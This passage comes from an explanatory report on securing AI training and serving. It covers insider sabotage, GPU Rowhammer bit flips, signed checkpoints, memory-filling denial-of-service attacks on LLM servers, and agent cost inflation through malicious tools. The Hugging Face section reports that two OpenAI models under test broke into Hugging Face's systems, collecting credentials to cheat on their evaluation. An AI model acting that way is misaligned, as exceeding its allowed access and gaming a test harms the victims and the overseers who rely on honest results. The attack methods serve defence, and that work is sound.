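| Staff accounts | Someone deletes data or stops jobs | Jobs fail now and then, or wait longer for chips |

Engineers usually notice a crash within hours and lose only the work since the last good checkpoint, but damage that causes no obvious failure can last for the whole run.

### Finding a small slowdown

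If Olmo 3's 47 days of training had run 5% slower, they would have taken about two and a half days longer, and Ai2 might well have blamed ordinary cluster faults.

A developer can detect small slowdowns sooner by measuring speed under controlled conditions. Suppose that training speed varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3%, and someone slows it by 2%. The average over *n* days has a standard error of 3%/√*n*, so the loss takes nine days to reach twice the standard error. A short test job, run every morning on the same idle machines, might vary by only 0.5%. The same loss would then be four standard deviations and show on the first day. The test job has to use the same code and packages as the real run, or it will miss the change.

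Speed measurements won't reveal a setting that makes the model learn less from each token, because the machines still run at full speed. To find such a setting, the developer can train small models on identical data with the current code and with an older version it trusts, repeating each run to allow for random variation. If the current code does worse, the developer can test the version halfway between the two, then keep halving the range. If just one of 64 changes caused the problem and each result is clear, six comparisons are enough to find it.

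### Two insiders in China

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training. The company said he had disrupted a research project in the commercial technology team but had not affected its large models or products, according to a translation of its statement in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*.

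Rumours put the damage at more than 8,000 chips and millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. Futurism quotes an anonymous commenter who claimed the team lost several months of research, but nobody has confirmed this.

In November 2024, ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), accusing him of altering code to disrupt training, Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, citing an October 2026 Bloomberg report, says the court found that Tian had broken his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about 6% of what ByteDance had sought), and stripped him of all his wages.

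Tian told Bloomberg that he had acted wrongly, but his account is much milder than ByteDance's. He said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. The interference, the dismissal and the breach of contract are therefore well established, but the size of the loss is not. It is also unclear from published accounts of the judgment whether the court accepted that Tian had altered code.

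A second case did more visible damage. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer at a Beijing company whose department moved to new servers in the summer of 2024. Managers told staff that they would lose access to the old servers, but his login still worked in September. He used it to delete the files of another department, which made AI games, and then went home. When maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, 89 terabytes were gone and the department's training had stopped. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

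Prosecutors concluded that the engineer wanted storage space for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's machines. By these accounts, both men wanted computing resources, and neither was working for a state or a rival. A developer that watches only for spies and angry employees could miss people like them.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Many developers, including Ai2, distribute their models through Hugging Face, so an intruder there might reach many users at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an AI system. The AI used a malicious dataset to run its own code on a machine that processes datasets, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

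The intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face checked its published software and found it clean. It also found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. This is a weaker assurance than a completed check, but nobody has reported an altered model since.

Hugging Face didn't know at the time whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI said that two of its models were responsible. According to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP, OpenAI had been testing them with reduced safeguards, and they broke in to find secret information to help them cheat on the test. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, objected that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards. He is right about where the responsibility lies, though Hugging Face would have needed the same defences either way. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face published a 23-page report later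 in July and that OpenAI promised a fuller account of its own.

The investigators wanted AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models unexpectedly refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. It advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. Running the model on their own machines also keeps stolen passwords in the logs inside the organisation.

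### Flipped bits in a chip's memory

Someone who shares a chip with a developer may be able to damage a model without access to its files. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that nearby cells lose their charge, which can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first such attack on a separate graphics card, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

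The attack worked under fairly narrow conditions. The researchers used Nvidia's A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off and the attacker and victim taking turns on the same card. They produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but found none on the A100, a data-center chip, or the RTX 3080, a laptop chip.

One flip was enough to ruin a model. Across five image-recognition models, the worst of 50 attempts with a single flip cut average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. One of the models fell from 80% to 0.02%. The damage depended on which bit changed. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, as

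weight = ±2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

The exponent *e* has five bits, and the highest is worth 16. Flipping that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Flips in *m* changed a weight by at most about 6%, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A model this badly damaged would fail a simple test, and reloading it from an intact file would repair it. The danger may be greater during training, because the next checkpoint could preserve a damaged weight. The experiment didn't test damage during training or include language models.

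TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that Nvidia responded by recommending error correction. On the A6000, error correction slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. Newer chips with error correction built into their memory turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

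The advice to turn on error correction held up for about a year. Error correction can repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two, but if three are wrong, it may "correct" them to another wrong value. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) flipped far more bits than any earlier attack on graphics cards, up to about 378,000 per gigabyte with error correction off. With it on, the attack caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each error disabled the card until someone reset it. The researchers also used such errors to take control of the host computer.

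The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on four types of card with error correction enabled. This overstates the result, because the researchers rented three of the cards from cloud companies that didn't let them turn error correction on. They found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory. The H100 chips that trained Olmo 3 use high-bandwidth memory, so the demonstrated risk is mainly to workstations and smaller cloud services.

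The Next Web reports that there is no software patch. According to OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, Nvidia now recommends combining error correction with a setting that limits the card's access to the host's memory, monitoring error counts and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each card. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. For important models, developers can avoid much of the problem by not sharing cards with strangers, but they still have to be careful about what outside software they run on those cards.

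### Limiting what one person can do

Under *two-person approval*, nobody can change an important training run alone:

1. The author submits the exact change, including any new settings and package versions.
2. A colleague who didn't help to write it reads it and approves it.
3. The system records a hash of the approved version and refuses to run anything else, so a later edit needs a new approval.
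4. Changing the approval rule also takes two people, even for the owner of the account.
5. In an emergency, one person can act alone, but the system reverses the change after a day unless a colleague approves it.

Requiring a second person to review changes makes secret changes harder, but a tired reviewer can miss a subtle fault, and two people can conspire. Review also slows research. A developer might reasonably require it for shared code and large training runs, and let researchers change their own small experiments without it.

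*Narrow access* would have stopped the Beijing engineer, but code approval wouldn't have, because the engineer changed no code. Each account should be able to do only what its owner's current work requires, and access should end on a fixed date unless a manager renews it. When a team moves, an administrator should cancel the old logins that day and then try one to confirm it fails. If Tian's version of events is accurate, letting interns stop only their own jobs would have been enough in his case.

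Deletion needs extra care. The system can hide deleted files for a week before erasing them, and alert someone when an account deletes far more than usual. At least one backup should be under an account that nobody on the training team controls.

Investigators also need a record that an insider can't quietly rewrite. In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the new entry:

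*hₙ* = hash(*hₙ*₋₁, entry *n*)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the developer should send the latest one to an outside organisation every hour. The attacker could then rewrite at most an hour's entries unnoticed. The log can't reveal an action the software never recorded, so the people whose actions it records shouldn't be able to turn recording off.

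### Pinned packages and signed files

*Pinning* a package means fixing its exact version and hash, so that software installs only that file. A developer should also pin indirect dependencies, keep its own copies of packages, and wait a few days before using new versions. Both malicious versions of LiteLLM would have been gone from the public collection before such a wait ended. But a pinned package also keeps its known faults, so urgent security fixes need a faster process in which two people check them.

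A *digital signature* lets a developer check where a file came from. Software combines the file's hash with a private key that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it.

For checkpoints, the procedure could be:

1. The training system signs each checkpoint as it saves it, using a key that staff can use but not copy.
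2. The signature also covers the run's name, the step number, the code version and the hash of the previous checkpoint.
3. Before loading a checkpoint, the system checks the signature and confirms that this is the step it expected.
4. If the check fails, the system stops and alerts someone who doesn't work on that run.

An old checkpoint still has a valid signature, so without the step number, an attacker could swap in last week's file and waste a week of training. Hawkins also warns that some model file formats can run commands when a computer loads them, so developers should prefer formats that hold only numbers.

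A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't show that a model works well. If tampered code damages a checkpoint, the system will still sign it. An attacker with access to the signing key can also produce valid signatures. A signature doesn't protect against a memory fault that changes the weights after loading.

Signatures also protect only the files they cover. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the weights of 15 models unchanged but altered two kinds of file that often come with a model: the small program that prepares its inputs and outputs, and the settings that program reads. Together, the altered files changed the answers after the models had produced them. Checking only the weights would have found nothing wrong, so the signature should cover everything in the download.

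If a hub like Hugging Face were compromised, users could still detect a tampered model by checking the original developer's signature, as long as they got the public key from somewhere the intruder couldn't replace it.

### Repeating some of the calculations

A chip can return wrong numbers without reporting an error, because of a manufacturing defect or tampered software. The developer can look for this by repeating a random sample of training steps on other machines. If 1% of steps are wrong, repeating 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run of 100,000 steps, that adds 0.3% to the computation. If only ten of those steps are wrong, the same 300 checks have just a 3% chance of finding one, so sampling works much better against a persistent fault than a brief one.

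To repeat a step, the developer needs the same data, the same settings and the exact state of the model beforehand. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that state takes up about 384 gigabytes, at a typical 12 bytes per parameter. Saving all 300 states would take over 100 terabytes, but the developer can delete each one after checking the step it belongs to. The choice of steps should be secret, because an attacker who knew it could avoid tampering with those steps.

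Repeated runs of the same computation differ slightly even without tampering, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The developer can measure this normal variation and investigate any larger difference, but this check will miss an attacker who keeps the errors small enough. Forcing a fixed order makes exact comparison possible but usually slows the computation.

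The second set of machines should run software that a different team built from the approved code. If both sets use the same tampered library, their results will match even when they are wrong. If the fault is in the approved code, independently built copies will have it too, and the developer will have to find it by comparing small models trained with older versions of the code.

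## Keeping the service running under hostile load

Hostile traffic can make a model too slow or too expensive to use, even if nobody has tampered with the model itself. The damage depends more on how the server divides its chips among users than on the amount of traffic.

### How one model serves many people

A language model server handles each request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt, which takes a burst of computation and largely determines how long the user waits for the first token. It then produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

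The server works on answers in batches because writing one at a time would leave much of the chip idle. In older systems, each batch ran until its longest answer was complete. If 15 users wanted 100 tokens each and one wanted 2,000, 15 places sat empty for 1,900 steps while other people queued. *Continuous batching* fills each place as soon as it becomes free. *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's guide to the popular open-source server vLLM, explains it as one of the main techniques.

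### The memory each conversation occupies

A model computes sets of numbers called keys and values for every token it reads or writes, and it needs them again for each later token. The server stores them in the chip's memory, in the *key-value cache*, to avoid recomputing them. A conversation's share of the cache grows with each token, and the server normally frees it only when the answer is finished.

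*vToken* (2026) gives the size of the cache as

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × head width × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the server stores both keys and values. Heads are the parallel parts of a layer that compare tokens with one another. In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so the formula should count only the sets. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, with eight sets in each and a head width of 128. In a 16-bit format, each number takes two bytes:

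2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 0.15 megabytes

Suppose the model runs on one Nvidia L40S, which has 48 gigabytes of memory, and the server may use 90% of that, or 43.2 gigabytes. The weights take up about 16.4 gigabytes. The remaining 26.8 gigabytes can hold about 180,000 tokens, or slightly fewer in practice because the calculations also use some memory. That is enough for 360 conversations of 500 tokens, but only five of 32,000 tokens.

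Older designs needed far more memory. *vToken* calculates about 0.8 megabytes per token for a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, so one conversation of 32,000 tokens would take more than 25 gigabytes. The conversation and the model's weights together wouldn't fit on this card.

vLLM hands out the cache in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as each answer grows. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced this method, which wastes much less memory than giving every conversation one long unbroken stretch. But the server admits requests without knowing how long their answers will be, and all the users draw on the same pool.

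### Floods, expensive requests and inflated bills

In a *network flood*, the attacker sends more traffic than the developer's connections or web servers can handle, though the model itself may do no extra work. An attacker who sends *resource-intensive requests* needs far fewer of them, because each one is valid and ties up a lot of computing or memory. *Inflated bills*, or "denial of wallet", occur when someone makes a customer or the developer pay for useless work, which can happen while the service is working perfectly.

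These attacks show up in different measurements. A flood raises the number of connections or requests. With resource-heavy requests, that number may look normal while memory fills and waits get longer. An inflated bill may show up only in the accounts. A developer that monitors only whether its service is up will miss the inflated bill and may notice resource-heavy requests late.

### The attacks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

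OpenAI reported partial outages of ChatGPT on 7 November 2023 and a major one the next day. It blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", according to SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*. A DDoS, or distributed denial-of-service, attack floods a service with traffic from many machines at once. Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed* reports that the group said it would target any American company and had picked OpenAI for its supposed support of Israel. In October 2024 American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group, which commentators had earlier suspected of being a Russian front.

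DeepSeek's trouble in January 2025 lasted longer. On 27 January, a week after releasing R1, the company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations. It never specified the kind of attack, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025), so the details come from security companies.

NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) reports two waves of flooding attacks on DeepSeek's chat service, on 20 and 25 January, and three on its API between 25 and 27 January. DeepSeek changed its network addresses on 28 January, and two new waves followed that day. Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* reports that another company, XLab, dated the first attacks to 3 or 4 January, before R1 came out. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks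 on Deepseek* (2025) notes that XLab linked the attacks to two botnets (networks of hijacked devices), RapperBot and HailBot.

The floods were probably real, but they may not explain the whole disruption. The waves that NSFOCUS timed add up to only about five hours, while users had problems for several days. DeepSeek's app had also just overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's free app chart, so large numbers of legitimate new users were arriving at the same time.

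NSFOCUS concludes that a professional team was probably behind the attacks, partly because the attacks followed DeepSeek to its new addresses. This is weak evidence, since anyone can look up a website's current address. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for other websites, reports that renting part of a large botnet costs only a few hundred to a few thousand dollars (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025, *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*).

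Yoachimik and Pacheco also found that web floods against a sample of generative AI companies rose by as much as 347% month over month in September 2025. They don't give the starting level, so the increase could come from a few large attacks. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* again describes generative AI services as heavily targeted, this time in the largest floods.

No major AI developer seems to have confirmed that a traffic flood caused an outage in 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time on 3 September, and that the companies blamed a routing error, an infrastructure fault and an outage at a computing center. Free Press Journal's *China's AI Chatbot DeepSeek Suffers Longest Outage* reports that DeepSeek was down for more than seven hours in March and gave no explanation,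 so that outage shouldn't count as an attack either.

Traffic floods can still take down a modern service. TechRadar's *Bluesky reveals recent outage was caused by major DDoS attack* (2026) describes one that disrupted the social network for about 24 hours in August.

In the third quarter of 2026, 96% of the network floods that Cloudflare (2026) blocked ended within ten minutes. Engineers can't respond that quickly, so protection has to run automatically at all times. It also has to run in front of the model, on a network large enough to absorb the traffic. Requests without a valid login or key should never reach the expensive chips that run the model. Automatic protection can also drop legitimate traffic, as some systems did in July 2026.

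### Why long answers do little harm until memory runs out

Earlier researchers designed prompts that make a model produce needlessly long output, and warned that these could slow a service for everyone. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a vLLM server running Qwen3-8B on one L40S card, in batches of 16. Even when 50% to 75% of requests were hostile, ordinary users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how users respond to waiting implies that a 5.7% longer wait would reduce a host's usage by less than 1%.

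Continuous batching explains most of this. A long answer occupies one of 16 places, while the other 15 keep emptying and filling. Wang and colleagues show that each hostile request adds, on average, at most the time needed to process its prompt divided by the number of places. If processing takes 100 milliseconds, that is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer runs. The proof assumes that the server has spare places and memory. By the estimate above, 16 conversations would have to average more than 11,000 tokens to fill this card's memory.

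Once the cache is full, two things go wrong:

- **Blocked queues:** vLLM normally admits requests in order of arrival. Suppose there is room for 5,000 more tokens, the first request in the queue needs 8,000, and the next 20 need 300 each. Nobody gets in, although most of those waiting would fit.
- **Repeated work:** Answers already under way keep growing. When they no longer fit, the server removes the newest one, deletes its cache and later computes it again from the beginning. A few extra tokens from one user can therefore make the server redo thousands for another.

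In their main tests, Wang and colleagues compared earlier attacks that forced long answers with a new attack that deliberately kept the memory full. The table shows ordinary users' average wait for the first token, in seconds, over five runs on a single card.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | New attack, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
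| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that the new attack multiplied the wait by about 75 for Qwen and 742 for Gemma, compared with no attack. For the small version of DeepSeek R1, it multiplied the wait by 68, and ExtendAttack did more damage.

Wang and colleagues call the earlier attacks "largely ineffective", which is too strong, because long answers are harmless only while the server has spare memory. In these tests, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack often filled the memory and forced the server to remove answers, and they made users wait at least five times as long. Engorgio never forced a removal and barely changed the wait.

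A developer should monitor how full the cache is, how often the server removes unfinished answers, and how long users wait for a first token. Counting requests would give little warning. Engorgio sent Qwen 4,613 requests with almost no effect on the wait, while the new attack sent 180. In the main tests, each run of the new attack cost less than a dollar at typical prices.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The server used vLLM's default settings, with one shared pool of memory, no limit on any customer's share, and no filter on prompts. Wang and colleagues did not attack a live service, and they don't claim the method works everywhere. The attack had no effect on waiting times for a Llama 3.1 model limited to 8,192 tokens per conversation.

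An attack of the same strength also stopped working when Wang and colleagues spread one model over eight cards. With Qwen3-8B, eight cards would hold about 2.2 million tokens, 12 times as many as one card, because they need only one copy of the weights between them. But the developer would have to pay for eight cards, and a determined attacker could send more traffic. Attacks are cheaper in busy periods because honest users have already filled part of the memory. In a test based on real traffic patterns, this cut the attacker's cost by about 40%.

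An attack's effect also depends on the server software. On SGLang, another popular open-source server, the older attacks on Gemma raised the wait to between 175 and 267 seconds, while the new one raised it to 212. SGLang reserves memory in advance for the expected answer, so fewer requests can fill the memory pool. Developers should therefore load-test their own software and settings.

### Inflated bills

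A thief with a customer's access key can run up the customer's bill directly. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico lost control of their bill this way within two days in February 2026. The owner of a website for a Brazilian tire shop described a similar loss in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026). He had created a key for Google Maps in 2021. When he turned on Google's Gemini models for another project years later, the old key could use them too, and in June 2026 his card was charged $7,500 within an hour. Both accounts come from the victims. The thieves may only have wanted free use of a model, but the customer is charged the same amount whatever their motive.

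AI agents create a less obvious way to inflate bills. An agent calls outside tools, such as a search service, and usually keeps their replies in its conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and the customer pays for all of it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, calculate the total input over *N* model calls as

*NP* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

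where *P* is the length of the opening prompt and *T* is the length of each tool's reply. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and each reply has 2,000, 20 calls use 400,000 tokens of input and 40 calls use 1.6 million. Doubling the number of steps makes the input four times as large. A malicious tool can exploit this by sending long replies and giving the agent reasons to continue.

In 243 test sessions with models from six families, a session's total input reached as much as 14,293 times the input to its first call. The first prompt can be very short, so this ratio overstates the financial damage. The most expensive attack session would have cost $3.40, which is 136 times the $0.025 maximum for an honest session. An agent may run thousands of sessions a day.

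A tool can make an agent issue many more calls without returning anything false. In *OverServe* (2026), a tool accurately reported whether two systems had finished synchronizing, while updates kept arriving in the background. In each of two runs, the agent made 42 calls, an 8.4-fold increase, and 38 of them were status checks. The attacks in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) raise costs while the agent still finishes its task correctly, so a customer who checks only the results won't notice them.

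Deleting old replies would stop the repeated charges, but agents often need those replies. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, Zhang and colleagues' agents completed only 2 when the software deleted the history. When the software compressed the history instead, they completed 10 with one provider's model and 11 with another's.

Under pay-per-use pricing, the customer pays for these attacks, and the developer earns more at first. Under a flat subscription, the developer pays. Either way, the developer has reason to offer spending limits, because a customer who gets a shocking bill may leave. The developer can also restrict each new key to one service, which would have protected the tire shop. But a hard spending limit can cause an outage if an honest customer's product suddenly becomes popular and uses up a month's budget in a day.

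### Limits on each customer's memory

A developer can prevent one customer from filling the cache by limiting each customer's share. On a card that holds 180,000 tokens, a 10% limit allows each customer 18,000, so an attacker would need ten customer identities to fill the cache. Wang and colleagues warn that limits on individual accounts do little if one person can open many. The limit should therefore apply to the organisation or payment method behind the accounts.

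A fixed limit on each customer's memory would make the server reject a law firm's 60,000-token contract even at night, when the GPU was empty. The developer can let customers borrow idle memory and remove the borrowers' requests first when others need the space. The firm can then use the service at quiet times, but at busy times it may have to wait while the server repeats work on a request it removed. A marketplace such as OpenRouter is harder to handle because it may look like one very large customer while serving thousands of unrelated people. It needs a larger limit, and it should pass on an identifier for each of its own customers.

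### Admission rules

When a large request doesn't fit in memory, the server can let smaller ones go ahead of it. This removes most of the delay from blocked queues, but the large request may never start if small ones keep taking the free memory, and an attacker could send small requests to cause this. After, say, 30 seconds, the server could stop letting others pass and reserve freed memory for the large request. Small requests would then have to wait again, though for a limited time.

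*Fair queuing* serves customers in turn, so that someone with 1,000 requests waiting can't hold up someone with one. If every customer gets an equal number of turns, an honest company that pays for heavy use gets no more than a casual user. Allocating turns in proportion to what customers pay is fairer to that company, but it also lets an attacker buy a larger share.

Wang and colleagues also suggest removing the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one. This would make the system more likely to remove an attacker's long answers, but also honest users' long documents, which take the most work to redo. None of these rules fully protects answers already under way, which still slow down when memory is nearly full.

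Filtering prompts is less promising. Filters can recognize the garbled text that some attacks use, but the plain-text version of the new attack looks like ordinary writing. The developer can instead look for customers who repeatedly trigger the longest possible answers. People who use a model to write novels or large programs will show the same pattern, so it is better to slow and review these accounts than to ban them automatically.

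### Output budgets

A strict limit on conversation length makes memory use predictable. If no conversation can exceed 8,192 tokens, the card in the example can run 21 at once with no danger of running out of memory. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it can safely run only five.

A low limit cuts off honest users' longest jobs. A half-written program may be useless, although the customer has paid for it. A model that reasons at length might reach the limit before it writes anything the user can see. Wang and colleagues doubt that strict limits can last, because customers increasingly want to use very long documents. One compromise is to keep a modest limit on the shared machines and send longer jobs to separate ones, where customers expect to wait.

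For agents, a budget should cover the whole task, since each step may be short. Zhang and colleagues compared a fixed limit of $0.10 per task with a budget that allowed more spending as the agent made progress. The agents completed 13 of 24 honest tasks under the fixed limit and 22 under the flexible one. This was a small test with one model, but it suggests that a fixed spending limit can stop a lot of useful work.

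### Priority classes

When capacity runs short, the server can handle some requests first. A developer might put hospitals and emergency services first, then other paying customers, then free users, and finally overnight jobs. The heaviest honest users often suffer most, because a company that processes a million documents usually buys the cheapest class. The developer can reserve a small share of capacity for each class so every job eventually finishes.

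Giving some accounts priority also makes them more valuable to steal. An attacker with a hospital's key would have their requests served first, so even the highest-priority class needs a memory limit.

### Planned reduced service

A developer can decide in advance which features to give up under attack, and in what order:

1. Pause overnight jobs. Customers with large jobs miss their deadlines, but people waiting for an answer notice nothing.
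2. Shorten the longest answers for free users. This frees memory quickly but interrupts long writing and programming tasks.
3. Stop new registrations. Existing customers keep their service, and an attacker can't open more accounts.
4. Turn off very long documents. This saves a great deal of memory, but some customers may be paying mainly for that feature.
5. Offer a smaller model. More people get an answer, but the answers may be worse, and customers' software may not work properly with the replacement.

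DeepSeek took the third step in January 2025. It said on its status page that existing users could "log in as usual", according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Global Times reports that for a time the company restricted every way of registering except with a Chinese mobile number, so many people abroad may have been unable to join just as the app reached the top of the charts. The restriction would have partly helped an attacker who wanted to slow DeepSeek's growth.

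The developer should tell customers about each step as it takes effect, especially a switch to a different model, because customers who don't know about the switch may think the usual model has got worse. Error messages should specify how long customers' software should wait before retrying, with a different delay for each customer. Otherwise, thousands of programs may retry at the same moment and overload the service again as it recovers.

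## Preparing for the loss of a data center or provider

Limits on memory and conversation length help only while a developer still has machines to run its model on. In March 2026, Iranian drones knocked out several of Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and Amazon never recovered some of the data in them.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Each region of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has at least three *availability zones*, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). The zones are physically separate but no more than 100 kilometres apart. If a fire or power cut stops one zone, the others are supposed to take over its work.

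On the afternoon of 1 March, what AWS called "objects" struck one of its zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE, and that another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

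*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the strikes stopped two of the UAE region's three zones and impaired one in Bahrain. Rented computers, file storage and databases failed. Customers who lost service included three large banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app.

AWS at first expected to need "at least a day" to restore power and connections, but it soon stopped giving estimates, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. The recovery went badly:

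- **April:** Damage to a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline.
- **30 April:** AWS said that neither region could support customers' applications and that repairs would take several more months. It had stopped charging customers there, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports.
- **15 September:** AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, and promised more news about Bahrain in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

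Redundancy within one region didn't help because it protects against accidents that affect one site. Two zones 100 kilometres apart won't normally catch fire on the same day, but an attacker with several drones can hit both in one raid. AWS admitted that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

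Most customers escaped permanent loss. After the first strike, AWS advised them to move their workloads out of Bahrain, and most did so before the second zone failed in April. Customers required by law to keep their data in the country, such as banks and government agencies, could not move to a working region abroad. A developer with such customers should agree with them beforehand where their data may go in an emergency.

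The effect on AI services is much less clear. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software, but none at an AI developer. The American military was using Anthropic's Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, and an Iranian news agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site to learn what part such centers played in military operations. AWS declined to comment on this. Kahn wrote on 9 March that nobody had established whether the strikes affected American military computing. TechRadar reported that some military capabilities went offline, but this doesn't show that Claude did.

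The strikes have had a clearer effect on plans for new AI data centers. The UAE has considered spreading out a major AI complex and putting parts of it underground. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned complex there but had still not signed a lease in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

### OpenAI's outage of 23 July

An ordinary mistake can also cut off a region. OpenAI (2026) describes an outage on 23 July 2026 that affected ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's developer service. During routine network maintenance, a system run by one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers wrongly extended the work to other devices, including some that carried traffic into and out of the supplier's regions. Machines in the affected region could no longer reliably reach users or the other services they needed.

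The disruption began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic to other regions 65 minutes later. The supplier undid the change and restored the connections by about 11:26 a.m., but its automatic flood protection then switched on in more regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic there too. Engineers had to get the protection lifted and network limits raised, and the last services recovered at about 2:26 p.m.

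OpenAI doesn't explain why the protection switched on. Perhaps the sudden return of so much traffic looked like an attack. Regions that the original mistake hadn't affected also failed, because they shared the protection system. Two regions that depend on one login service have the same weakness.

Like the strikes, the accident made a whole region unusable, but it left the machines and data intact, so the service came back in under seven hours. Planned reduced service is enough for an outage of seven hours but not one of six months, so a developer also needs a plan for replacing capacity that may not come back.

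### The Fireworks AI breaches

Sometimes a developer has to leave a provider whose machines are running normally. Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). On 6 October 2026, it discovered that an intruder was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder had read customers' job settings, where they kept keys to other systems. Fireworks later found that the intruder had also reached billing information and, in a limited number of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights.

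A second breach, which leaked more customer data, came through the company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the hosting company was attacked on 23 October, and that the next day an intruder used it to enter Fireworks' development machines and run a program there.

Three customers have described what happened to them:

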